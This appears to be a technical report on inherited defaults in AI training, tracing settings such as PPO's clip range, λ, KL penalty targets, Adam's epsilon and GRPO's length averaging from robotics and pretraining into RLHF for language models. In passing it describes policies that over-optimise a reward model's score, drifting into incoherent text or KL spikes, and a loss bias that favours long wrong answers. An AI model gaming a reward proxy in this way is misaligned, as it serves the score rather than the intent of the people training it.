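# Inherited Defaults in AI Safety Research: Settings, Metrics and Test Formats Carried Over from Other Fields

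## What an inherited default is and how it moves between fields

An inherited default is a setting, metric or convention that people chose for one purpose and reuse for another without justifying or testing it again. Such defaults are found throughout AI safety research, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its researchers train and test language models with methods developed around video games, comment moderation and school examinations, and these methods tend to come with preset values. Some of those values suit the new purpose well, but others skew the results, and researchers can easily overlook a value that nobody on their team chose.

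### The Ariane 5 precedent

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of a fault in guidance software that its builders had kept from Ariane 4. One routine in that software aligned the guidance platform before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Arianes it kept running into the flight so that ground crews could restart an interrupted countdown without a fresh alignment of 45 minutes or more. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and did not require it. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the routine stayed "for commonality reasons", presumably because nobody saw a reason to change software that worked.

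Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A value related to that speed grew too large for the 16-bit integer the software had to convert it to, and the guidance computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed the same way a moment earlier. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that overflowed, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin made protection unnecessary. The margin was wide enough on Ariane 4, but nobody had checked it for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, so no test included it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault.

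Keeping the old code was defensible, because its many flights were evidence that it worked and any change would have carried risk. But that evidence came from Ariane 4's flight path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that the source code included no justification for leaving the variables unprotected. Had it included one, a later engineer might have noticed the assumption. The Board recommended searching all flight software for implicit assumptions and giving justification documents the same attention as code.

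In machine learning, a badly suited default is harder to notice than one that causes the loss of a rocket. A model with a badly suited setting usually still works, only somewhat worse or differently, and a badly suited metric still produces a number that looks like any other.

### Borrowing and inheriting

Borrowing from another field is acceptable in itself. Deliberate borrowing differs from an inherited default in that someone argued for the new use and tested it.

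The discount factor is a clear example of an inherited setting that researchers reconsidered, and they changed it because its purpose did not carry over to language models. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, this number (written γ, between 0 and 1) makes distant rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. That makes sense for an agent that makes many decisions in sequence. But a language model in training typically gets one reward for a whole response, and discounting would shrink the credit for the opening words merely because they come first. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that implementations therefore usually set γ to 1, so that the algorithm treats every word as part of the same action.

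Keeping the old value can be just as deliberate. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren, 2020) measured the "tuning risk" of hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training begins, on 59 datasets. Tuning risk is the performance lost by leaving a hyperparameter at its default. For some hyperparameters, the default was no worse than a tuned value, and in some cases it beat a short automated search. An untuned setting is therefore not always a mistake. However, these results do not show that defaults are reliable in general, because Weerts and colleagues first used a procedure to find reasonable default values, and a number from an unrelated field has had no such screening.

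The same value can therefore be an inherited default in one paper and a tested choice in another. The term "inherited default" describes how a setting came to be used, not whether it does any damage.

### The stages at which defaults enter

Developers of language models collect text in bulk, largely from the web, and filter out material they judge to be poor or unsafe. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across that text. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts. Developers usually correct this with further training on example answers.

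The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons between responses, so that it can give any response a single score. Then the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores.

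Researchers usually evaluate a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Safety researchers also train simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, to detect properties such as lying.

### Carriers

A default's carrier is whatever takes it from one field to another, most commonly library code. *Learning Multiple Defaults for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) observes that practitioners often neglect tuning and use the values that came with the software. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, reached language models through library code, with settings carried over from work on video games and simulated robots.

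Random seeds are a harmless example of how widely a template can spread a default. Training a model involves random choices, and a seed is an arbitrary number that makes them repeatable. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) randomly sampled the model cards (description pages) of widely downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In that sample, 56% of the cards listed a fixed seed, and 84% of those gave it as 42, the value that a common template fills in. There is no general reason to prefer 42 to 41, so its popularity shows how many developers left the template unchanged.

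Settings also spread through appendix tables. One team lists its settings there, and the next team copies them to save time or to stay close to the original. A copied setting can affect a study's results even when it is not the subject of the study. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) looked at studies that train models on competing datasets to find out which data are better. It found that researchers often chose hyperparameters without justification, and its experiments showed that different choices could change which dataset appeared better.

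Researchers who reuse a benchmark suite take on both its questions and its scoring rules. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that around two in five reused material from earlier ones. The choice of tasks is also a setting, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that it can significantly change which algorithm looks best.

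Pretrained components are the hardest carriers to inspect, because their makers' decisions are built into a finished model. Safety researchers adopted one such component, Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing and found that most people in the field could choose among a few well-established tools but no longer controlled the decisions about how those tools work. One interviewee recalled that a widely shared piece of evaluation code relied on an unstated assumption about the format of its input, which led to "massively inflated evaluation numbers" on a well-cited dataset.

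### Why defaults persist

The most defensible reason to keep a default is that researchers who use the usual dataset and settings can compare new results with old ones. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) acknowledged this advantage even while criticising the field's fixation on a few familiar datasets. Anyone who changes the setting has to rerun the earlier methods or give up the comparison.

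Rerunning experiments can take a lot of computation. Lambert reports that in studies of large-scale reinforcement learning for language models, a single ablation run, which changes one part of a method to see what it contributed, can take 10,000 to 100,000 hours of processor time. But leaving a setting alone can delay progress. Direct Preference Optimization, a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning stage, appeared in May 2023 but produced no clearly influential model for months. The breakthrough models of late 2023 all depended on a lower learning rate, the setting that governs how large each training update is.

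Readers also cannot question a choice that a paper never mentions. The software that runs a finished model can affect its measured performance, but *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that only 36% of 2,257 papers without published code named that software. Outsiders don't often repeat the work either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an outside attempt to break the system) of its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 28%, but outside checks would be uncommon even at that rate.

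Old choices can outlive their reasons through what economists call path dependence. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a process path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, can strongly influence its outcome. His example is the typewriter. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in what became the QWERTY layout to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. By the mid-1890s newer mechanisms had removed the need, but manufacturers were still settling on his layout. Because typists and machines had to match, each additional QWERTY typist made the layout more attractive to the next buyer, and refitting a machine cost less than retraining a typist. In research, shared code and comparable results plausibly keep old choices in place in the same way. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) argues that machine learning is extremely path-dependent, citing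 high switching costs and the strong influence of available hardware on the field's direction.

David held that the industry had standardised on the wrong keyboard. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes a series of challenges by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis to the accuracy and relevance of that history. The dispute is a useful caution about inherited defaults, because a choice can survive through habit and still be as good as the alternatives.

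Computer science adds its own pressure to reuse tools across fields. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "portability trap" for the failure to understand that a tool designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues partly blame professional training, in which programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning libraries also encourage reuse by sorting problems by the form of the task, so one classification algorithm appears equally suited to predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance. Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, and their concept fits a toxicity score better than a formula for averaging training errors, where a mismatch may have nothing to do with social context.

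### What each case has to establish

For a metric or a test, mismatch usually means a loss of construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where a "construct" is something that can't be observed directly, such as a personality trait. Researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, which requires assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests are much easier to count than offences, but a person may reoffend without being arrested, or be arrested without having reoffended. Anyone who reuses the score also adopts the assumption that arrests are an adequate measure of reoffending.

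A test that was valid for its first purpose can become invalid when it is reused for another. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. This is sensible for students, but a model's score on those questions would not predict its performance on questions with larger numbers.

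Mismatch can also come from a difference in aims. Navaie argues that mainstream AI research optimises average performance, while safety research has to bound the worst case. A metric averaged over thousands of ordinary responses may work well for measuring average performance but give a safety researcher little information about the rare harmful response.

Four things together make a case of an inherited default with consequences:

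1. A documented origin. A paper, code release or product record shows who made the choice and for what purpose.
2. A carrier. There is a traceable route, such as a shared library or a reused benchmark, from the old use to the new one.
3. A mismatch with the new setting. Some assumption behind the original choice no longer holds.
4. A measured effect. Researchers changed the default, kept the rest as constant as they could, and recorded the difference, which may turn out to be negligible or even to favour the default.

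Ariane 5 meets all four conditions. It meets the last because investigators reproduced the failure by rerunning the guidance software with the actual flight trajectory. The seed 42 has an obvious carrier but no evident mismatch. For machine learning settings, the origin is often the condition with the weakest evidence, because a plausible story about where a number came from is easy to construct afterwards and hard to confirm. Origins that are only conjecture are identified as such in this report.

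## Settings from video games and simulated robots in RLHF training

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for agents that start by acting at random (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017), whereas a language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins. Researchers changed the discount factor when they applied PPO to language models, but they kept the clip range of 0.2 and the λ of 0.95. Both values are still library defaults in 2026, and researchers have tested both on language models.

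### How PPO updates a language model

PPO works in rounds, each using one batch of scored responses. It estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better or worse the result was than expected at that point. It then uses the same batch for several gradient steps, or small adjustments to the model's parameters, that make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The updated model writes the responses for the next round.

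Reusing a batch saves computation, but after the first gradient step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. The further it drifts, the less reliable the advantages become. PPO tracks the drift with a probability ratio for each token:

r = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that wrote the batch

Every ratio starts the round at 1. PPO then maximises the average, over all tokens, of

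min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here A is the advantage, ε is the clip range, and the clip function keeps r between two limits, which are 0.8 and 1.2 when ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 12%, after which the token contributes nothing more to the update. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the token with the positive advantage has fallen to 7%, the unclipped term is smaller, so the objective uses that term and training can still correct the error. Clipping removes the incentive to go past a limit, but updates from other tokens can still push a ratio beyond it.

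To judge what was "expected", PPO trains a value function, V, which predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Each token then yields a one-step signal:

δₜ = rewardₜ + γV(next state) − V(current state)

If the prediction jumps after a token, that token seems to have helped. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed for simulated robots, adds up these signals with shrinking weights:

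Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value function V. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the next prediction, which keeps noise low but lets any error in V bias the update. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving the reward received minus the initial prediction. This removes the bias from V, but each token's advantage then varies with everything that follows it.

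In RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the signal from that token has a weight of 31% at the first token of a 24-token response and 0.6% at the first token of a 100-token response. The rest of the credit must come through the value function. Setting γ to 1 therefore removed one discount on early tokens but left the discount from λ. This remaining discount does no harm if the value function is accurate, but in practice the value function is still being trained.

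### Where 0.2 and 0.95 came from

Schulman and colleagues first suggested a clip range of 0.2 in passing ("say, ε = 0.2"), then tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, chosen because they needed little computation. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They ran each setting three times per task, for a million time steps per run, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. They tested only three clip ranges, and 0.2 did best, averaging 0.82 against 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. With no clipping or other limit on policy updates, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

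The Atari experiments in the PPO paper used a clip range of 0.1 that shrank to zero during training. The value of 0.2 that later spread to language models therefore comes from the simulated robot experiments, although PPO is also known for its results on games.

The 2017 paper set λ to 0.95 in every experiment and did not compare alternatives. It gives no reason for the choice, but the value probably comes from the 2015 work, which has the same first author. In that work, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a walking biped. When the biped had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. A value of 0.95 is within the first range and just below the second.

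Later work cast doubt on how much clipping contributed, even on simulated robots. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, and examined nine details of PPO's code that were absent from the core algorithm or mentioned only in passing. These details accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward, and a version that kept them but dropped the clipping performed about as well as full PPO on the tasks tested. One of the details was a second clip, on the value function. The 2017 paper gives an ordinary squared error for the value function, so anyone who adopted the code also adopted a restriction that is missing from the published formula.

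### OpenAI's 2019 code and the KL constants

PPO's settings entered RLHF for language models through OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. They used PPO2, an existing OpenAI implementation. They set γ to 1, made four passes over each batch, chose their own batch sizes and learning rates, and kept "default values for the other parameters". The inherited settings were good enough to make the method work. When the model was trained on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

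The team also needed something that robots had not required. A policy that chases a reward model's score without restraint drifts into incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model:

R = score − β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the original model)

The average of that logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. This penalty limits how far the policy moves over all of training, whereas clipping limits its movement within one round.

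A fixed β caused a problem for the experimenters. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore wrote a controller that raises β when the KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below. In the code, each update multiplies β by

1 + (relative error, limited to ±0.2) × n ÷ horizon

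where n is the number of responses processed. With the style tasks' batches of 1,024 responses and a horizon of 10,000, β could change by about 2% per update. The paper gives a target of 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Huang, Liu and von Werra (2023), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of that code, list a target of 6 for both.

Those targets were for 24-token continuations. Because the KL adds up over a response, a target of 6 nats allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. On a 500-token answer, the same target allows 0.012 nats per token, about a twentieth as much. For their own longer task, writing summaries of up to 75 tokens, Ziegler and colleagues did not use the controller and instead fixed β at 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on the other.

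### What the open libraries ship

After 2019, these settings spread mainly through TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The *PPO Trainer* documentation page for version 0.11.4 describes the trainer as "heavily inspired" by OpenAI's later summarisation work, but the trainer's defaults closely match the 2019 style tasks. The adaptive KL controller is on, with a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The default learning rate, 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, is the one Ziegler and colleagues used for the style tasks, and it is too unusual for the match to be a coincidence. The default model name is GPT-2. Users who loaded a larger model and asked for long answers would have kept a KL target meant for outputs of a sentence or two, unless they changed it.

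By August 2026, the maintainers had replaced some of these values and kept others. The table shows which ones changed between the 2017 paper and Hugging Face's documentation from that month.

| Setting | Robots, 2017 | Atari, 2017 | OpenAI style tasks, 2019 | TRL 0.11.4 | TRL, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | PPO2 default | 0.95 | 0.95 |
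| Discount γ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| KL penalty on the reward | none | none | adaptive, target 6 or 10 | adaptive, target 6 | fixed, β = 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, shrinking to 0 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The library no longer has the target and horizon settings, and PPO is now in a section labelled experimental. The clip range and λ remain, as does the value clip, which is set to 0.2 like the clip range. The value clip setting is questionable on its face because it limits how much a predicted reward can change, so how strict it is depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Swift, another open training library, documents the same values for the clip range, value clip, λ and KL coefficient, under the same parameter names.

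Hugging Face used PPO to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, leaving the clip range and λ at their current defaults. The judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before PPO. The defaults therefore work adequately on a short task, but the test did not compare them with other values.

Research papers also reused these numbers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports a minimal hyperparameter search and otherwise mostly "standard and readily available settings", including a clip range of 0.2, a value clip of 0.2 and four passes per batch. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) used the same clip range and number of passes. It also used an adaptive KL penalty, which it credits to Ziegler and colleagues, with a starting coefficient of 0.2, the default in old versions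 of TRL. It allowed responses of up to 512 or 768 tokens.

Other teams did tune the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results and that values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing such methods with simulated human feedback, replaced the adaptive controller with a fixed coefficient, tuned to 0.02 for training on human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. This tenfold difference within one project suggests that no single coefficient works as a general default. *AlpacaFarm* notes that suitable values depend on the scale of the rewards and on when training stops.

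*AlpacaFarm* also identified a less visible default. Off-the-shelf PPO code for language models tended to rescale the advantages within each minibatch, the portion of a batch used for one gradient step. This made training unstable when minibatches were small, so *AlpacaFarm* rescaled the advantages across the whole batch instead.

### Testing the clip range and λ on pretrained models

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the company Cohere (2024) ran the most direct test of the two robot settings. In *Back to Basics*, they argued that PPO's safeguards address a problem that RLHF mostly lacks, because a pretrained model starts from a policy that already works. An agent that starts from random parameters has not yet learned which actions are sensible. Its reward estimates are noisy, and one large update in a bad direction can ruin its policy, as happened in the robot task without clipping.

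Ahmadian and colleagues measured how a language model's probability is spread across the tokens it could select at each step. In a Llama model trained on example dialogues, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the likeliest token held about 60% of the probability at each step after the first, and the top 16 held more than 90%. The model therefore rarely selects from outside a small set of its possible actions. As a result, sampled responses vary less, and so do the updates computed from them.

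They then varied λ while training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences about dialogue. Reward was highest at λ = 1, which ignores the value function's intermediate predictions, and fell steadily at the inherited 0.95, then 0.5 and 0. This fits the argument that noise is already low when training starts from a pretrained model, so reducing it further isn't worth the added bias.

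The clip range affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average across all the tested combinations of model and dataset. Turning off both this clipping and the value clip made no meaningful difference to learning. Removing the probability ratio as well, with λ set to 1, turns PPO into vanilla policy gradient, a much older and simpler method. This slightly improved the reward.

In the final comparison, GPT-4 judged each method's responses against reference texts from the datasets. On summaries, vanilla policy gradient won 70.4% of the time and PPO won 67.6%. On dialogue, the win rates were 36.4% for vanilla policy gradient and 29.2% for PPO with one base model, and 52.3% and 32.0% with the other. The last gap is hard to attribute to clipping alone, because PPO's responses there averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient, so the PPO run may have gone wrong in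 some other way. The experiments that switched clipping off are better evidence about the clip range than these win rates.

The training schedule also made clipping unlikely. Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps on each batch. At the first step, the policy is still the one that generated the responses, so every ratio equals 1 and none can be clipped. The 2017 robot experiments used ten passes over at least 2,048 time steps in minibatches of 64, or at least 320 gradient steps per batch, with a learning rate hundreds of times higher. Clipping was therefore much more likely to limit how far the policy drifted in those experiments.

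### Long reasoning runs

A year later, the same clipping value of 0.2 caused trouble in another kind of training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems through long written reasoning, rewarding correct final answers. They started from GRPO, a relative of PPO that drops the value function and judges each response against others sampled for the same question, but keeps the clipped ratio. Early in training, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, collapsed. The responses sampled for a question became nearly identical, which left the model little to learn from.

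Yu and colleagues traced part of this to the upper clip limit. Because the limit is a ratio, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops encouraging a further increase. A token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore slows the growth of unlikely tokens, which may open a new line of reasoning, but doesn't restrain the most likely ones.

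Their remedy, "clip-higher", separates the two limits. They kept the lower one at 0.2, since loosening it would let training push more tokens' probabilities towards zero, and raised the upper one to 0.28. Entropy then stayed higher, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 36% to 38%. They added several changes in sequence, so the size of this gain depends partly on the order, and it could include some noise. The effect on entropy is stronger evidence that the upper limit had been constraining training.

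The two results are compatible. *DAPO* took 16 gradient steps per batch where Ahmadian and colleagues took two, which gave ratios more time to reach a limit. It also depended on the model discovering new solutions, so rare tokens mattered more than they do when training improves short replies. Both results reflect the concentration of probability in a pretrained model, which keeps ordinary updates stable but leaves most alternatives at the low probabilities where the upper limit is tightest. However, the experiments also differed in algorithm, reward, model and response length, and neither isolated the number of gradient steps. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that a default with no effect in one regime can have an effect in another, so testing it in one regime doesn't show whether it matters elsewhere.

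### One epsilon in two versions of Adam

A default can also change in meaning while its number stays the same. Huang, Liu and von Werra found such a case when they rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code line by line. The original used TensorFlow, an older machine learning framework, and ran only on a specific configuration of eight graphics processors. Their version used PyTorch, which TRL is also built on. They recorded the original program's prompts, responses and rewards, then checked whether the new code made the same updates from them.

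At first it did not, and the cause was Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. It divides m by the square root of v so that parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. A small constant, epsilon (not the epsilon that sets PPO's clip range), keeps the divisor away from zero. Both averages are too small at first because they start at zero, so Adam corrects them by factors that depend on the step number *t* and on two constants, β₁ and β₂.

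The original paper on Adam gives two versions of the formula. PyTorch follows one and TensorFlow the other. Written in the same form, with α as the learning rate, the update in both is

α × [m ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ)] × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) ÷ (√v + E)

E is epsilon in TensorFlow and epsilon × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) in PyTorch. Both libraries use the same name for the setting, so a developer can copy the value from one to the other without any warning.

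With the usual β₂ of 0.999, PyTorch multiplies epsilon by √0.001, or about 0.032, at the first step, so an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ acts like 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ in TensorFlow. It acts like 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ by step 100 and 8 × 10⁻⁶ by step 1,000, so the two versions converge. The early difference matters most for parameters with small gradients. For a gradient of 10⁻⁵, the first update is about 3% of the learning rate in TensorFlow and 50% in PyTorch, about 16 times larger. For a gradient of 0.01, the two updates are almost equal.

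Huang and colleagues compared the policies after the first two epochs of training:

| Measure | Original, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow's formula rebuilt in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

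PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far, as measured by KL, and triggered 4.4 times as much clipping. The change in formula was the cause, since restoring the formula brought back the original behaviour almost exactly (last column). Even PyTorch's Adam clipped only about 2% of ratios, in line with the low rate Ahmadian and colleagues later reported.

The effect depended on model size. With the smallest GPT-2, final performance was roughly the same under both versions of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's Adam produced sharp early spikes, and in one sentiment run the KL reached 17.5, nearly three times the controller's target. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the policy was over-optimising the reward model's score. With TensorFlow's formula, their code closely matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks. They found training on the summarisation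 tasks slow and brittle, and did not try to fully reproduce those results.

TRL's default epsilon for Adam in August 2026 was 10⁻⁸, which in PyTorch acts like 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the first step, about 30,000 times smaller than the constant in OpenAI's original runs. The default learning rate has also fallen to about a fifth of the 2019 value. Because the learning rate roughly limits how far Adam can move a parameter in one step, the smaller epsilon does not necessarily cause the same overshoot.

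## Averaging the training loss over each response

An inherited default can be an operation as well as a number. In reinforcement learning for language models, training code computes a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) for each token, then combines these losses into a single update. Commonly used code averaged them within each response first and then across responses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this averaging makes training penalise each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer.

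### From fixed blocks to responses of any length

In pretraining, developers pack text end to end into blocks of a fixed length, say 4,096 tokens, and average the loss over each block. Since every block has the same number of tokens, averaging divides each block's total loss by the same constant, which keeps the numbers at a convenient scale and gives every token equal weight.

Responses in reinforcement learning can range from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. If the code averages the loss over each response, it divides by the number of tokens in that response, so each token has less weight in a long response than in a short one.

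A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. To raise the expected reward, training should multiply the gradient of that whole sum by the response's advantage. There is no mathematical reason in the method to then divide by the response's length. Doing so has the same effect as shrinking the advantage of long responses, as if their rewards had been closer to average than they were.

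### The two divisions in GRPO

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, puts this average into its formula. As Lambert explains, doing without a value function saves memory, because PPO's is usually another copy of the language model, but GRPO typically needs more responses per question. For a group of G responses to one question, GRPO maximises

(1/G) × Σᵢ **(1/|oᵢ|)** × Σₜ min( rᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ )

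with

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) ÷ **std(R)**

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, Rᵢ is its reward, and the expression inside the second sum is PPO's clipped objective. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty, which many later projects leave out. The two terms in bold, which divide by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, are in dispute.

If two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each have an advantage of −1, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a penalty of 0.01 and each token of the long one a penalty of 0.001. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers. If both answers are correct and have an advantage of +1, training reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly, which favours brevity. Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias.

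The second division changes how much each question counts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy writes eight answers to each of two questions:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantages before division (correct, wrong) | Advantages after division (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |

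Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the advantages by about 3 for the harder question and by 2 for the balanced one, which raises the harder question's relative weight by half. The gap widens with group size, and the multiplier reaches 4.1 for one correct answer in 16. Some developers might want extra weight on hard questions, but the formula gives the same boost to questions that the policy has nearly mastered, because seven correct answers out of eight give the same standard deviation as one.

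This difficulty bias doesn't apply when all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the question contributes nothing. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers per problem on two popular training sets and found that only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced both correct and wrong answers. *DAPO* samples more questions and discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

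Rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues point out that researchers typically compute the standard deviation across a whole batch, which gives every question the same divisor. GRPO instead computes it within each group of responses to the same question, so the divisor varies from question to question.

### Dr. GRPO and the conjectured origin

Liu and colleagues also checked five open implementations of PPO for language models: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They reported that all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. This mismatch between formula and code existed before GRPO.

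They speculate that the averaging originated in pretraining code, where it was harmless because the context length is constant. This is plausible, since the operation is the same in both places, but they cite no commit history or developer's account that documents the copying. The origin is the weakest part of this case, since the shared libraries are a clear way for the averaging to spread and the mismatch follows from the algebra.

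Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In code, it replaces each response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean reward. Subtracting the mean reward of the *other* responses is an established way to reduce noise without biasing the update, and Dr. GRPO's advantage differs from that only by a factor of G ÷ (G − 1), which the learning rate can absorb.

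To test the correction, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers without losing accuracy. Dr. GRPO changes both divisions at once, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The length term is the more likely cause of the difference in length, since it acts on length directly.

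### Growing responses as a sign of reasoning

Besides wasting computation, the bias mattered because researchers had treated response length as evidence about what models learn. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first training it on example answers. The model's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many observers took this as a sign that it was developing skills such as checking its own work. Wolfe describes the same pattern in *GRPO++* as a model naturally learning to use more computation on hard problems.

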